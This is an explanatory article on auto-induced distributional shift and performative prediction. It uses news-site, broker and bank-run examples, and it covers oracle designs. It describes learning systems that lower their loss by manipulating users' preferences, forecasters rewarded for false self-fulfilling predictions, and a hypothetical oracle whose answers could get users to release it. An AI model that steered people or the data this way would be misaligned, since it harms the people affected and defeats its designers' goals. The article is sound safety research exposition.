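# Auto-induced distributional shift: when learning systems gain by changing the data they will face

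## What does it mean for a learning system to change its own inputs?

Auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) is a change in a machine learning system's input data caused by the system's own outputs. The standard example is a recommender, the software that picks which articles, songs or videos a website shows each user. What a recommender shows today affects who returns tomorrow and what they click, and those clicks are the data it has to predict next. ADS matters to AI safety researchers because a system can sometimes score better by making its data easier to predict than by getting better at its task. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has claimed that social media recommenders already do this by changing their users.

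Suppose a news site scores its recommender on how well it predicts clicks. Half the visits come from sports fans, whose clicks it predicts correctly 90 percent of the time, and half from general readers, whose clicks it predicts correctly 40 percent of the time, so overall accuracy is 65 percent. The recommender can raise this figure by predicting better. If it learns that general readers read local news at weekends, and its accuracy on them rises to 50 percent, overall accuracy rises to 70 percent. It can also raise the figure by filling the front page with sport. General readers may then leave until they make up only a tenth of visits, which raises overall accuracy to 85 percent, though the recommender predicts no individual reader better than before. Or they may stay and come to like sport, so that the recommender predicts 80 percent of their clicks correctly, which also brings overall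 accuracy to 85 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, but *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) starts from the same choice between predicting users better and changing the users.

### Learning from examples and learning from reward

In supervised learning, a program trains on many examples, each pairing an input x (such as a reader's history and the articles on offer) with a target y (the article the reader clicked). Training adjusts the program to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from the targets. The theory usually assumes that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they all come from one fixed probability distribution and no example depends on any other, as with repeated rolls of the same die. Under that assumption, a prediction cannot affect later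 examples, so the program can lower its loss only by predicting better.

Recommenders routinely violate the i.i.d. assumption. Industrial recommenders implicitly treat past and future clicks as i.i.d. even though user behavior changes quickly (*ELBO_TDS*, 2025). Some of the shift also comes from the recommender itself. As Felekis, O'Riordan and Corcoll (2026) point out in *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation*, a recommender trains on logs that already reflect which items the deployed system showed.

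Reinforcement learning never makes the assumption in the first place. Here the learner, or agent, takes actions. Each action earns a number, the reward, and also helps determine the situation the agent meets next. Sutton and Barto's textbook, in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, defines the quantity the agent should maximize as the discounted return:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and sets the weight given to later rewards. At γ = 0, only R₁ counts, and Sutton and Barto call an agent with this discount factor "myopic".

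The discount factor γ determines whether a learner gains by giving up accuracy now to make later data easier to predict. Suppose that pushing sport at a browser loses one correct prediction today and then gains, on average, 0.2 of a correct prediction on every later visit. With γ = 0.9, the later gains total 0.2 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 1.8, which is more than the loss. With γ = 0, the later gains count for nothing. A change in future data can improve only future scores, so a myopic learner (γ = 0) gets no credit for causing one. Myopia is still not a fully dependable remedy for unwanted ADS, because Krueger and colleagues found in toy experiments that some nominally myopic training methods taught the behavior anyway.

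### The shift and its two forms

Distributional shift is any change over time in the distribution that the data come from. Auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) is the part caused by the learner's own behavior. As a contrast, Krueger and colleagues describe a crash-prediction system that is trained on summer data and then encounters snowy roads. The system didn't cause the snow, so this shift is not ADS.

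The joint distribution of inputs and targets splits into two factors, P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x). The first gives how often each input turns up, and the second how the target depends on the input. Either can change. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found the field using at least six names for much the same thing and proposed definitions that Krueger and colleagues build on:

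- **Covariate shift** is a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays as it was. On the news site, the mix of readers changes but each reader's tastes do not.
- **Concept shift** is a change in P(y | x) while P(x) stays as it was. The same readers visit, and they now click on different things.

Krueger and colleagues illustrate covariate shift with an outlet that publishes inflammatory material, which appeals to people with extreme views and alienates moderates. This change in audience can improve a recommender's measured performance, which reinforces the choice of material. Their example of concept shift is the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to find a claim more believable if they have encountered it before. Experiments by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found the effect for fake news stories after a single exposure, but not for wildly implausible statements such as that the world is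 a perfect cube. Those experiments measured belief, and Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that they are presuming people who believe a story more will also click on more stories like it.

A recommender can easily cause both changes at once. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set that combination aside, partly because they thought it was rare but mainly because they thought it was impossible to solve at the time.

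It is hard to tell from a log how much of a shift is auto-induced. *Inherit4Rec* (2026), another paper on industrial recommenders, attributes changes in P(x) to user populations, the items on offer and "exposure policies", meaning the rules for what users get to see. The system causes changes in exposure policies but not the arrival of new items, and user populations may change because of the system or for outside reasons. *ELBO_TDS* adds flash sales and marketing campaigns, which are caused by the company rather than the learner. To attribute a shift to the learner, one has to know what the data would have looked like if the learner's outputs had been different.

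### Where the term comes from

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) traces the idea that forecasts can change what they forecast to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them false. David Krueger and his co-authors began their work in the spring of 2018. Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Jan Leike and Shane Legg wrote a first version, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, which Krueger presented at a workshop of the ICLR machine learning conference on May 6, 2019. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike followed it in September 2020 with a longer paper that introduced the name ADS.

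In February 2020, other researchers published the closely related idea of performative prediction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of that literature, describes it as the notion that a model's predictions influence the outcome they forecast. ADS is a little broader, because it also covers systems that act without predicting anything. The bigger difference is that Krueger and colleagues focus on whether a learner has an incentive to cause the shift, and whether training will lead it to act on that incentive.

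Later authors sometimes conflate the shift with the incentive to cause it. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, defines ADS as a system altering the data distribution "in pursuit of reward", then drops that condition a page later. The confusion comes partly from the 2020 paper, whose introduction uses the term for the way a recommender makes its users easier to predict, but whose formal definition requires only that the algorithm's behavior cause the shift. The formal definition is more useful because many cases of ADS don't benefit the learner.

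*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) gives a clear example of auto-induced distributional shift (ADS). Its model summarizes passages of a book, then summarizes the summaries, and so on up to the whole book. During training, the input summaries came from a different model, so when the model runs on its own summaries, its inputs differ from those it trained on. This shift gets worse at higher levels of summarization, and it only hurts the model's performance.

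Recommender systems can also shape their own training data, and do worse as a result. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a field experiment, describes how this happens. A system estimates how much a user likes a category, shows more or less of it accordingly, and then retrains on the user's responses. If the estimate is too low, the user sees little of the category and gives few responses that could correct the estimate, so the error can persist.

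### Incentives: present, revealed, pursued

Krueger and colleagues therefore describe incentives separately from shifts. An incentive for a behavior is *present* to the extent that the behavior would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training experience, the learner would come to perform the behavior more often than chance. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually performs the behavior. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*, and the learner behaves as if the incentive did not exist.

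On the news site, each of these can hold without the next. For example, there can be a shift without an incentive if the recommender predicts browsers and sports fans equally well, at 90 percent accuracy each. A front page full of sport might still drive browsers away, but accuracy would stay at 90 percent, so the recommender would gain nothing from the shift.

With the original figures, the incentive exists because losing most of the browsers raises accuracy from 65 to 85 percent. It may still be hidden if training credits each recommendation only for its own click, because a browser's departure next month then doesn't affect the credit that recommendation receives.

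Now suppose the site runs several recommenders, each with its own share of the audience, and every month replaces the least accurate with copies of the most accurate. Losing browsers affects which recommenders this outer loop selects, so the loop can reveal the incentive. Even then, the recommenders may not learn to drive browsers away. It may be too hard to learn which articles repel them, there may be too little data, or converting browsers to sport may improve accuracy more than losing them.

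Ordinary machine learning practice includes a familiar example of a hidden incentive. A model would score higher on the test set if it fitted that set's quirks. This incentive is always present, but the model never learns to act on it because engineers keep the test set out of training. Hiding an incentive can therefore be good design. The danger is that engineers may not know the incentive exists, or may not know which feature of the training process hides it. A seemingly harmless change of method can then change the model's behavior while the metric stays the same.

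Whether an incentive is "revealed" to a learner is hard to test, because the term concerns what the learner would do with more capacity and more data. If a recommender drives nobody away, the incentive to do so may be hidden from it, or the recommender may be too weak or too briefly trained to pursue that incentive. Krueger and colleagues tried to avoid this ambiguity by using environments so simple that they could expect a learner to pursue any incentive revealed to it.

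### When the shift is welcome

ADS is not bad in itself. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that warns drivers of imminent collisions. When it predicts a crash, the driver brakes and the crash does not happen. The warning makes the prediction false and leaves fewer crashes in the data the system will see, as its designers hoped. Much prediction about people is also meant to change what happens. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* observes that we predict health outcomes to cure disease, and predict poverty to alleviate it. In reinforcement learning, systems are normally meant to influence their later inputs. For example, a car that learns to steer well will see more open road and fewer ditches.

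Acting on a prediction can also make it false, as in a medical case that Krueger and colleagues take from Rich Caruana and colleagues. A model trained on hospital records predicted a lower risk for asthmatics with pneumonia than for other pneumonia patients, because doctors had been treating the asthmatics more aggressively. A hospital that relied on this prediction to treat asthmatics less aggressively would harm them and make the prediction false. This harm could happen without the model having any incentive to cause it, since the model's accuracy would fall along with the patients' health.

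The collision warning changes its data in a way that serves its designers' goal, which was to reduce crashes. The news site, however, was meant to predict the interests of its existing readers, so a change in readership does not serve its designers' goal, even if measured accuracy is high.

### What the metric leaves open

This gap between the accuracy figure and the designers' goal is an example of what researchers call a specification problem. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety: Specification in Machine Learning*, a brief from a research center at Georgetown University, distinguishes the task designers want done, the proxy objective they write down, and what the system actually does. On the news site, the proxy is click accuracy. It doesn't restrict how the system achieves that accuracy, so a system that reaches 85 percent by changing the readership fully satisfies it.

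The standard advice, given by Sutton and Barto, is to use the reward to specify what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it. A chess program should earn reward for winning rather than for capturing pieces, or it may learn to capture pieces and lose. This advice is sound for chess because the rules already exclude illegitimate ways of winning. A program on a news site has no such rules to constrain it, and it can alter the readership.

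Krueger and colleagues judge it intractable in real-world settings to account for every side effect in the reward. They consider learning the reward from human feedback more promising, but a system can also earn better feedback by changing people's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. They propose managing incentives through the choice of learning algorithm. Even when the metric is fixed, the algorithm affects which ways of improving it a learner will discover, and a designer who hides the incentive to manipulate preferences does not have to list every possible manipulation in advance.

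A footnote in the paper distinguishes having no incentive to change people's preferences from having an incentive to preserve them. Suppose a good series of articles on housing leads some readers to care about zoning. A recommender with an incentive to preserve preferences would do better by burying the series. A recommender with no incentive either way would have no reason to bury or promote it for its effect on their preferences. Krueger and colleagues often prefer the recommender with no incentive, because they do not want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence. But that recommender may still change its readers' tastes by accident, and its objective will not penalize it for doing so.

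## When does changing the data lower a predictor's loss?

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, countered Morgenstern's pessimism about forecasting by showing that a forecast can change the outcome and still come true. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a short version of the argument. If ŷ is the published forecast and R(ŷ) is the outcome that follows it, both between 0 and 1, then the forecast comes true when R(ŷ) = ŷ. Such a forecast must exist if R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. The outcome cannot be below the forecast when ŷ = 0 or above the forecast when ŷ = 1, so the two must be equal for some forecast from 0 to 1.

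Suppose that a candidate would win 66 percent of the vote if the published forecast gave her zero, and that she loses one point for every ten points in the forecast because confident supporters stay at home. A forecast of 66 percent then produces a result of 59.4 percent, but a forecast of 60 percent is exactly right.

That forecast has zero error, so no other forecast can improve on it. Machine learning models can rarely make such a forecast, because two borrowers with the same records may behave differently, so even the best prediction leaves some error. If the remaining error depends on the prediction, a predictor can lower its loss by publishing something other than the truth.

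### Learning and steering

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), which first appeared in 2020, introduced the framework that brought this problem into machine learning. In this framework, θ stands for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and a *distribution map* D(θ) gives the distribution of inputs and targets that results from deploying the model with those parameters. For instance, if a bank's model rates an applicant as risky, the bank charges more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely, so the bank's future data depend on its model.

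This can happen without anyone gaming the system. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) distinguishes performative prediction from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people aim for it. Drivers who follow a route recommendation change the traffic without trying to manipulate the prediction.

The *performative risk* of a model is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

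PR(θ) = expected loss of model θ on data from D(θ)

Ordinary supervised learning has a fixed distribution in place of D(θ). Here θ appears twice, once in the predictions and once in the data, so there are two ways to lower the risk. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate them by comparing a new model θ with the model φ that is already in use:

PR(θ) = loss of θ on D(φ) + (loss of θ on D(θ) − loss of θ on D(φ))

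They call lowering the first term *learning*, because the predictor gets better at predicting today's data. The term in brackets measures *steering*, the change in loss that comes from moving the data. In the news site example, the loss is the share of wrong predictions. The recommender that learned about local news cut its loss on the existing readers from 0.35 to 0.30, entirely by learning. The recommender that drove browsers away still had a loss of 0.35 on the old readership but 0.15 on the new one, so its whole gain of 0.20 came from steering.

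### A biased prediction that lowers the loss

The news site's recommender lost no accuracy by steering, but steering can lower a predictor's loss even when it makes the predictions themselves worse. Suppose a broker publishes a forecast θ, between 0 and 1, of how far a share price will move tomorrow. The average move is 0 whatever the broker publishes, but an optimistic forecast calms the market, so the variance of the move (its average squared distance from the mean) is 1 − 0.8θ. The loss is the squared error.

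The expected squared error of a forecast is the variance of the outcome plus the square of the forecast's bias. The bias here is θ, because the true mean is 0. The performative risk is therefore

PR(θ) = θ² + 1 − 0.8θ

An unbiased forecast of 0 has a risk of 1. The lowest risk is at θ = 0.4, where the bias adds 0.16 and the calmer market removes 0.32, for a total of 0.84. The loss of each forecast on each set of data shows why ordinary training never finds it:

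| Forecast | Loss on the data that a forecast of 0 produces | Loss on the data that a forecast of 0.4 produces |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 0.4 | 1.16 | 0.84 |

A forecast of 0 fits any data the broker has collected better than a forecast of 0.4 does. But changing the published forecast changes the data, so the broker's choice is between a loss of 1.00 from publishing 0 and a loss of 0.84 from publishing 0.4. If a broker who has been publishing 0.4 retrains on recent prices, switching to 0 will appear to reduce the loss from 0.84 to 0.68. After the switch, the market becomes noisier again and the loss rises to 1.00.

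In the terminology of Perdomo and colleagues, the forecast of 0 is *performatively stable*, meaning that no other model has a lower loss on the data that this forecast produces. Retraining therefore returns the same forecast. The forecast of 0.4 is *performatively optimal*, meaning that no other model has a lower performative risk. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected there never contradict the model, even when a better model exists.

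The incentive to steer is common because a small step away from a stable point adds very little bias. Moving the forecast from 0 to a small number s adds s² to the loss through bias and subtracts 0.8s through reduced noise, so the loss is lower than at 0 for every s between 0 and 0.8. More generally, a stable model usually sits at the bottom of its loss curve, where the curve is flat and a small bias adds almost nothing to the loss, while the improvement in the data is roughly proportional to the size of the step. So if a small change in the model makes the data even slightly easier to predict, some steering lowers the loss. Steering does not help if the shift leaves the difficulty of the data unchanged, as when browsers and sports fans are equally predictable.

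In the terms of Krueger and colleagues, the incentive to publish 0.4 is present, but retraining does not reveal it. Optimizing performative risk does reveal it, and the learner will come to publish forecasts that there is no reason to believe. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues) studies the same gap for experts whose pay depends on their accuracy. It takes an experiment to tell whether a given training method behaves like the retraining broker or the optimizing one, and Krueger and colleagues built a small supervised test for this.

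### When retraining settles down

The broker's retraining reached its stable point in a single step because the mean of the price move never depended on the forecast. In general, each change to the model also changes the target, so one step may not be enough. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable point under three conditions.

The distribution map must have limited *sensitivity*, which is the most that the data distribution can move for each unit of change in the parameters. The distance between two distributions is the least work needed to reshape one into the other, as if each were a pile of earth. The loss must also be *smooth*, which means that a small change in the data or the parameters makes only a small change in the slope that training follows. Finally, the loss must be *strongly convex*, which means that as a function of the parameters it curves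 upward by at least some minimum amount everywhere, so each dataset has a single best model.

The three quantities combine into one number:

ρ = sensitivity × smoothness ÷ convexity

If ρ is below 1, repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model, and each round leaves the deployed model at most ρ times as far from that stable model as before. This is because changing the deployed model by some amount changes the best model for the resulting data by at most ρ times that amount.

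Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the framework with a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. To take specific numbers, suppose the coin lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ when the forecast is 0.5 + θ. A forecast of 70 percent makes the true chance 74 percent. Retraining moves the forecast to 74 percent, which makes the true chance 74.8 percent, and the process settles at 75 percent, where the forecast matches the true chance. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is about 83 percent, although the coin then lands heads only 77 percent of the time. Overstating the chance of heads moves the true chance further from 50 percent, which makes the coin easier to predict. This lowers the expected squared error slightly, from 0.1875 at the 75 percent forecast to 0.1833.

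Retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions does not hold. Suppose drivers avoid a road if the predicted chance of a jam is at least one half, and crowd onto it otherwise. If the model predicts 1, drivers stay away and the road is clear, so retraining produces a prediction of 0. Drivers then fill the road, retraining produces 1 again, and the cycle repeats forever. No stable prediction exists because the outcome jumps at one half. Without strong convexity, retraining can also alternate forever, however weakly the model influences the data.

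A further theorem shows that if the loss is strongly convex and changes only gradually with the data, the distance between any stable model and any optimal one is bounded in proportion to the sensitivity of the distribution map. Little is therefore left to gain by steering the data when a model barely affects them, but if the effect is strong, the bound is too loose to guarantee much.

These are mathematical results about assumed populations. In their experiments, Perdomo and colleagues used real credit data but simulated how applicants would react to the bank's model. The ICLR Blogposts article *Performative Prediction made practical* notes that most work in the area is theoretical and relies on strict assumptions, which makes the methods hard to apply.

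Finding an optimal model is harder than finding a stable one, even in theory. The broker can use yesterday's prices to calculate how any forecast would have scored, but has to publish 0.4 to learn how the market reacts to it. Performative risk can also be non-convex even when all three conditions for retraining hold, so gradient descent may lead to a poor solution. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe methods that deploy slightly different models, compare their losses after deployment, and move toward the better ones. A company that tries two recommenders on separate groups of users and keeps the one that performs better is doing a crude version of this search. Its comparison includes the effects of steering users, even if the company doesn't intend to steer them.

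### Stability without assumptions about people

The requirement that outcomes respond smoothly to predictions excludes many ordinary uses of prediction. Schools in Wisconsin, for example, give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and the actual chance of graduating jumps at that point. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) removes the requirement with a theorem that holds for any distribution map, continuous or not.

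An online algorithm repeatedly chooses a model, receives some data and updates the model. Its *regret* after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss that the best single model, chosen in hindsight, would have had on the same data. Regret is *sublinear* if it grows more slowly than T, so that the average regret per round falls toward zero. Many standard methods have sublinear regret, including gradient descent on convex losses.

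Farina and Perdomo prove that every algorithm with sublinear regret converges to performative stability if each new decision uses one of the T models it produced, chosen uniformly at random. On the data that this mixture generates, no fixed model has an expected loss lower than the mixture's by more than Regret(T)/T. The theorem assumes a bounded loss and an algorithm that does not randomize, and its basic version holds on average over the random data seen in training. For gradient descent on convex losses, this bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds.

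The guarantee applies only to the mixture, so the last model may not be stable and the sequence of models may never settle. Without the assumptions, no method can promise a single stable model, because one may not exist, as on the congested road. Farina and Perdomo also cite a 2026 result by Anagnostides and colleagues that computing a single stable model is PPAD-hard once ρ exceeds 1, which means nobody knows an efficient general method for it.

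On the congested road, a forecaster who retrains on all past days, not just the latest, produces forecasts that approach one half. The mixture of these forecasts becomes stable and, in this case, also optimal.

Following the theorem would move the broker away from the optimum. Regret compares models on the same data, even though a different model would have produced different data. If the broker keeps publishing 0.4, the daily loss is on average 0.16 higher than a forecast of 0 would have had on the same prices. This regret grows in proportion to time, so an algorithm with sublinear regret cannot stay at 0.4. It has to spend nearly all its time close to 0, where its loss is near 1.

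Sublinear regret therefore rules out lasting steering that sacrifices accuracy on current data, but not steering that doesn't. For example, if a coin's chance of heads always equals the published forecast, every forecast is stable, and the expected squared error ranges from 0.25 at a forecast of one half down to zero at 0 and 1. An algorithm that ended up at either extreme would have no regret, and its forecasts would have made the coin perfectly predictable.

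### Accurate forecasts of little value

A stable forecast can be as bad as any forecast available. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* proves that an efficient algorithm can always find *calibrated* predictions of an event, however people respond to them. Predictions are calibrated if they match how often the event happens, so that it happens on 70 percent of the occasions when the forecast is 70 percent. This result answers Morgenstern more fully than the theorems of the 1950s, which showed that a correct forecast exists but gave no efficient way to find it.

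The same paper constructs a case in which calibrated predictions are useless. When the forecast p is at most one half, the event happens with probability p + 0.01, and when p is above one half, with probability p − 0.01. A forecaster who switches at random between one half and a number just above it is calibrated to within any chosen tolerance. But the expected squared error is about 0.25, the highest of any forecast, and the predictions explain none of the variation in outcomes. Always predicting 0 or always predicting 1 gives an error of only 0.01, because the event then happens 1 percent or 99 percent of the time, respectively.

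The paper concludes that a good predictor "needs to actively *steer* the data", which follows if the goal is a low loss. But if the event is a student dropping out of school, a forecast that keeps nearly everyone in school has the same loss as one that drives nearly everyone out, so squared error doesn't favor either. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that designers can choose a loss that rewards the outcome they want. If they use plain accuracy instead, a learner that optimizes performative risk may steer in either direction.

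Research on performative prediction and ADS differs most clearly here. Work on performative prediction often treats a model's failure to use its influence as lost performance. Krueger and colleagues want to keep learning systems from improving their performance this way when the designers would not want them to. On their view, the broker's stable forecast of 0 may be the better result despite its higher loss, because it is honest and leaves the market alone.

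The two also describe the feedback loop differently. In the basic framework of Perdomo and colleagues, the deployed model fully determines the data distribution, regardless of what came before it. So a reader who came to like sport under last year's recommender would lose that taste as soon as the site replaced the recommender. The definition of ADS doesn't make this assumption, and it allows for outside causes of change. *Learning under Distributional Drift* (Zaichyk, 2025) similarly separates drift that the learner causes from drift that would have happened anyway. Later versions of performative prediction do let the data depend on the whole history of deployed models, and Farina and Perdomo extend their theorem to that setting.

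### How far a predictor can move people

The amount that a predictor can gain by steering depends partly on how much influence it has. A forecast from one small broker would hardly calm a market. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a measure of this influence. List the actions that a firm could take, such as changes to a ranking algorithm. For each action, estimate how far each user's data would move from where they would otherwise be, and average over users. The firm's *performative power* is the largest of these averages:

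P = the maximum, over available actions, of the average expected change per user

Suppose the news site could reorder its front page in three ways, which would change the share of a reader's clicks that go to sport by an average of 2, 5 and 12 percentage points respectively. Measured by this share, the site's performative power is 12 points, the largest of the three averages. The averages ignore the direction of each change, so readers who turn toward sport do not cancel out readers who turn away from it.

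A firm's performative power limits how much it can gain by steering its users. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner state that, under suitable conditions, the performative risk of a model fitted to current data exceeds the lowest possible risk by at most a constant times this power, P. A firm with no performative power therefore cannot do better than to predict the data it already has. They compare such a firm to a price taker in economics, a seller too small to affect the market price. A firm with enough power to move its users a long way may still gain nothing by it if they are no easier to predict afterward.

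In a simple theoretical model, Hardt and colleagues find that a monopoly has the most performative power, and that the ability to personalize predictions increases this power. Alternatives outside the market reduce it because users can leave. If two firms' services are perfect substitutes, competition reduces both firms' power to zero. Real news sites and video platforms are seldom perfect substitutes, so two competitors may each keep some power.

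Researchers can also estimate performative power without a full model of the market. Hardt and colleagues propose using sharp breaks in how platforms display content, such as the difference between one position on the page and the next, to measure how display affects what people do. Performative power is the largest effect that any available action could have, so the measured effect of a single action is a lower bound on it.

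## Would a system that only wants to predict well simplify its surroundings?

A widely trusted forecaster can have a lot of performative power even if it only publishes forecasts. This matters for an old safety proposal, the AI *oracle*, a system that only answers questions. People act on an oracle's answers, which undermines the hope that it will leave the world alone because it has no goals there. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) counts this influence among the fundamental problems with oracles.

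### Rewarding only the forecasts that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes that the oracle is superintelligent, that it would gain most by escaping its confinement, and that at least one of its possible answers would lead its users to release it. The paper proposes two designs meant to be safe even in this worst case.

Their *counterfactual oracle* can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Users ask about something measurable, such as a share price in three months. With a small probability, an "erasure" then hides the answer from everyone, and an automated system waits for the real price and scores the answer against it. In all other cases the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only afterwards do the users read what it wrote. The reward is

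R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, o is the answer, F is the true value, and S is a score such as −(F − o)². A manipulative answer works only if someone reads it, and in that case it earns nothing. The best answer is therefore the expected value of F in a world where nobody sees the forecast.

A forecast that would be right if nobody saw it can be wrong once it is published. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the forecast stayed hidden, each company earned a fixed profit. If investors saw it, the company earned 70 percent of that profit plus 60 percent of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 received a forecast of 6 and then earned 7.8. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. A published forecast of 10.5 would have come true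 for this company, but a counterfactual oracle is scored only on hidden forecasts, so it isn't rewarded for giving that number.

People often need a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when we ask about future risks, we want predictions that turn out false because we acted on them. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would lose reward by giving a warning that people heed. The paper also proposes a variant in which answers are erased only in the system's planning model, so nobody has to hide real answers.

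The design also restricts what users can ask. The question "will this treatment work?" gets a useful answer only if doctors would try the treatment even when the answer is erased. Users cannot turn to a second oracle when the first oracle's answer is erased, because the first oracle's best answer would then take into account the effect of people reading the second's.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, picks from a short list of answers that its designers believe to be safe. The list limits the damage an answer can do, but people read every answer, so the oracle can still gain from self-fulfilling ones. They write that the worst questions for this design are those where naming an unlikely outcome can make it likely.

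### How an honest scoring rule rewards certainty

A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if the honest forecast has the best expected score whenever forecasts cannot affect the outcome. Squared error has this property (with lower being better). Suppose a forecast p of some event makes the true chance of that event f(p). The expected squared error, which is again the squared bias plus the variance, is then

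(f(p) − p)² + f(p) × (1 − f(p))

The second term is largest when the true chance is 50 percent and zero when it is 0 or 100 percent. If the forecast cannot affect the event, this term is constant and the forecaster can gain only by being accurate. If the forecast can affect the event, the forecaster also gains by pushing the true chance closer to 0 or 100 percent.

Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI publishes the chance of a run on a bank. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, so that the true chance is

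f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent all come true, because one of the brackets is then zero.

| Published chance of a run | True chance of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The forecasts of 60 and 90 percent are equally honest, but 90 percent has a much lower expected error, even though it makes a run on the bank far more likely. Squared error also rates 10 and 90 percent the same, so a forecaster who only wants to minimize it has no reason to spare the bank. The forecast with the lowest expected error is that a run is certain, which is false and is also the most damaging forecast the newspaper could print.

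The pull toward extremes occurs under any strictly proper scoring rule, not just squared error. Under such a rule, the expected score of an honest forecast is a strictly convex function of the true chance, so its graph curves upward. Oesterheld and colleagues use this to show that among several self-fulfilling forecasts of a yes-or-no event, the best-scoring one is always the lowest or the highest. They also prove that for a random f from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it is 0 or 100 percent.

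The forecaster's influence limits how far the best-scoring forecast can be from the true chance. Let L be the sensitivity of the true chance to the forecast. Under squared error, the best-scoring forecast of a yes-or-no event differs from the true chance by at most L times the forecast's distance from 50 percent. The biased coin in the previous section reaches this limit. Its L was 0.2 and its best forecast was 83.3 percent, which is 33.3 points from 50 percent, so the limit is 0.2 × 33.3, or 6.7 points. The true chance of heads was 76.7 percent, lower than the forecast by that amount. The largest possible gap is 50 × L points under squared error and about 22 × L points under the logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened.

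For yes-or-no events, designers who know L can make the gap as small as they like by choosing a special scoring rule. But such a rule rewards accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare it to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. Even under such a rule, the lowest or highest self-fulfilling forecast still scores best. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the gap arbitrarily small, and the worst-case error is at least roughly proportional to L when L is small. In their simulations with five outcomes and randomly chosen linear responses, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the truth, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities.

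These results concern a forecaster that optimizes performative risk. A forecaster that only retrains has no incentive to choose an extreme, but it may reach one anyway, because the stable forecasts here are the self-fulfilling ones. In the bank example, what happens to the bank depends on the initial forecast. Repeated retraining raises a forecast of 70 percent to 90 percent and lowers a forecast of 50 percent to 10 percent.

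People sometimes change their behavior to match a forecast about themselves. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants repeatedly chose between taking one box and taking two, and saw an AI's prediction and the result after each of five rounds. When the AI always predicted two boxes, its accuracy rose significantly over the rounds because participants took two boxes more often. When it always predicted one box, its accuracy stayed roughly level. The AI followed a fixed policy throughout, so the shift improved its accuracy without the AI having learned to cause it.

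### Scores that leave certainty out

The problem comes from the second term of the expected error, so one remedy is to score only the first. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, prove that standard scoring rules cannot guarantee correct forecasts when forecasts affect outcomes. They propose scoring an unbiased estimate of the gap between the forecast and the distribution it brings about. For example, if the same forecast p applies to two independent events with outcomes y₁ and y₂ (each 0 or 1), then (y₁ − p)(y₂ − p) equals the squared gap on average. Under this score, the forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would tie, and 100 percent would score worse than all of them. But an estimate like this needs more than one outcome per forecast, and a forecast about a particular run on a particular bank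 has only one.

Another remedy is to forecast what will happen under each possible response. Suppose a forecast of many Covid cases leads a government to impose distancing, which keeps cases low, while a forecast of few cases leads to no distancing and many cases. Neither forecast can be right, but "few cases with distancing, many without" is right whatever the government does. Boeken and colleagues show that conditioning on the response solves the problem when the forecast affects the outcome only through that response.

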